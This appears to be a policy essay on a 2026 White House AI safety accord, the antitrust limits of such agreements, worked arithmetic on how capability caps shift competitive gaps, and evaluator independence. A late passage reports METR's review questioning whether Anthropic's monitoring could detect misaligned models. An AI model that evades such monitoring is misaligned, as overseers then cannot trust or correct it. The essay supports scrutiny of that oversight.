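President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". But on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Axios's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums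 up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Altman has suggested discussing perplexity under the accord, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

The accord gives them no antitrust exemption. Trump called it "morally binding", but only Congress can exempt an agreement from the Sherman Act. In the 1940 Socony-Vacuum case, the Supreme Court held that government officials' knowledge and approval of oil companies' price-raising scheme did not make it legal. A government mediator could keep the discussion away from prices and customers, but the mediator's presence wouldn't protect the resulting agreement from an antitrust suit. A Justice Department letter promising not to sue would help more, though it wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private customers, who can claim three times their losses.

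A proper antitrust waiver needs a statute. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already covers emergencies. It gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence, if the attorney general finds that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. A president who wanted to slow AI development might try to use it. Congress could also write a narrower exemption for named safety subjects, with an expiry date and published meeting minutes.

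Any of these would remove the legal risk, but a legally permitted cartel can still harm customers. An exemption that lets companies agree on a test does much less damage than one that lets them agree on a release date. In a statement described in Jack Clark's newsletter, about 1,337 employees of the leading laboratories had already called on the United States to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

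### Who gains from a cap

Suppose a leading company has a model that scores 100 points on capability and a follower has one that scores 80. Each improves by 10 points a month, so the follower is two months behind. Suppose the law then forbids anyone to pass 110 points for six months. The leader reaches the cap in one month and stops. The follower reaches it in three months and catches up.

The same cap can instead widen the leader's lead if the law also requires permission to train models above some lower level. Suppose any company needs an evaluator's permission to train a model above 90 points, and getting it takes six months. The leader needs no permission because it already has a 100-point model when the law begins. The follower reaches 90 points after one month and must wait until month seven. Meanwhile, the leader stops at the 110-point cap, then resumes improving when the cap lifts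 after six months. By the time the follower gets its permit, it is three months behind instead of two.

The leader can also gain by choosing which kinds of progress the rule limits. Suppose both companies gain 10 points a month and the rule freezes only pretraining. Pretraining accounts for 3 of the leader's points, because the leader is good at reinforcement learning, and 8 of the follower's. Under the rule, the leader gains 7 points a month and the follower gains 2.

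| Rule | Leader after six months | Follower after six months | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 140 | 20 |
| Cap of 110 on all capability | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| Same cap, with a six-month permit needed above 90 | 110 | 90 | 20 |
| Freeze on pretraining only | 142 | 92 | 50 |

The arithmetic assumes that the follower improves as fast as the leader and has the money to keep going, which overstates the follower's chances. It also assumes that six months of idleness would not harm the leader's staff and investors. But the direction of each effect doesn't depend on the numbers. The last row is Kaplan's complaint about perplexity, seen from a competitor's side. Nobody outside the companies knows who would benefit from a pretraining freeze, because the companies don't publish how much of their progress comes from each stage.

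Amodei's waiting period would mostly slow the leading company. If a company is three months ahead, a 90-day wait keeps it from using its new model in research until about the time a rival has one as good. Anthropic's 14-day rule covers only a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", so a follower catching up would never have to wait. A law worded the same way would remove most of the research advantage of being first, while a law that made every model above a fixed threshold wait would leave the gap roughly unchanged. Amodei would also let an agency extend the wait, and that power matters more for competition than the basic period because an official could use it against one company and not another.

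Musk's version, in which research continues but companies hold capabilities back from the public, would be the worst for competitors. The laboratory would keep improving with its best model while start-ups that rent models used an older one. Anthropic's current practice is partly similar. Its wait ends after 14 days, but it has paused general release until its filters catch misuse better, so its own researchers could be using a model that no customer can buy. The company has also delayed full internal use of one frontier model, and it gives up revenue by not selling. A legal limit would be fairer to rivals if it restricted a developer's internal use for at least as long as it kept the model from customers.

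A follower the law doesn't cover would gain the most. In the example, an uncapped rival starting at 80 passes the leader's 110 in the fourth month and reaches 140 by the sixth. Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, which limits how long a purely American cap could last. His remedy is tighter export controls on chips. These are meant to hold foreign rivals back, so the Global Times was roughly right about that part of the plan, whatever one thinks of the security reasons for it.

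### Evaluators as a bottleneck

Someone has to issue the permit in the example, and few organisations can judge a frontier model. If five licensed evaluators each needed three months for an assessment, they could complete 20 a year. Eight companies that each trained four new models a year would need 32. Twelve models would be waiting at the end of the first year, and a company with a large legal staff and a long relationship with its evaluator would find it easier to get to the front of the queue. If the law also made evaluators check a model before training and again before internal use, as Amodei's principles could require, demand might triple.

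Licensing can make the shortage worse, since it limits who may do the work, but it also lets the government refuse evaluators who are incompetent or too compliant. The FRONTIER Act would license the organisations that judge whether the largest developers' precautions are adequate. Anthropic's October draft, which Bullock criticised for leaving out licences, would have let developers pay their evaluators a fee that didn't depend on the result. Such a fee prevents developers from paying more for a favourable result, but an evaluator that blocks a client's model can still lose next year's contract. Credit-rating agencies had the same difficulty before 2008, when banks that issued mortgage securities paid for the ratings. A law could reduce the pressure by letting the Commerce Department assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers.

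A certificate is even more valuable if it protects the holder in court. Under an early version of California's SB 813, in 2025, private bodies designated by the state's attorney general would have certified AI models, and certified developers would have had some protection when injured people sued. Developers would have had a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier, and uncertified rivals would have faced lawsuits without the same defence. Amodei now rejects this kind of protection. "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability," he wrote in his November essay, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

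Embedded evaluators raise a different problem, because they spend their days with the people they assess and may come to defer to them. Amodei's precedent is the bank supervisor, and bank supervisors have faced this accusation. In 2014 ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published recordings that Carmen Segarra, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, had secretly made of her colleagues. She said that they deferred to the bank and that the Fed dismissed her for refusing to soften a finding. The Fed denied it. Goldman didn't choose its own supervisors, whereas under the White House accord each company works with an outside auditor or evaluator that the government doesn't appoint.

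### Whether METR is independent

Amodei named METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, as an example of the evaluators he had in mind. It had investigated OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and was already assessing Anthropic, so the two leading companies were relying on the same small organisation within a few months. METR also has ties to the industry. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR said in 2025 that it hadn't taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they had given it free access to models and computing credits. Its reliance on companies for access matters most, because a developer that disliked its conclusions could decline to invite it again.

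METR's study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows how an evaluator and an AI company work together. METR staff examined internal data and interviewed employees from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports their conclusion that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions" and accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions made the work harder to check. He defended the redactions because the details might have shown others how to go faster.

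METR could freely publish its overall conclusions on risk, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and removed much of the evidence METR had found most telling. In a summary that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR wrote that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. A company about to sell shares might not mind a finding of rapid progress, so METR's report is weak evidence of whether it would publish findings a client disliked.

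METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published on 20 October, is a better test. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough and, to a lesser degree, because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR published these criticisms six days before Anthropic filed to go public, which suggests it was not trying to please the company.

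Anthropic was also not obliged to act on any criticism METR published in its review. Under Amodei's principles, a licensed tester could block a release or stop a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so companies would have far more reason to influence the tester. METR's candour as an unpaid critic is therefore limited evidence of how it, or a commercial rival, would behave with that power. Mowshowitz reports that the laboratories are already giving embedded evaluators less than the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

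Stricter conflict-of-interest rules, such as a ban on evaluators who had worked for a frontier developer in the past five years, would reduce the risk of favours to a former employer. They would also exclude many of the people who know how these models are trained, and newcomers would have to wait longer for an evaluation.
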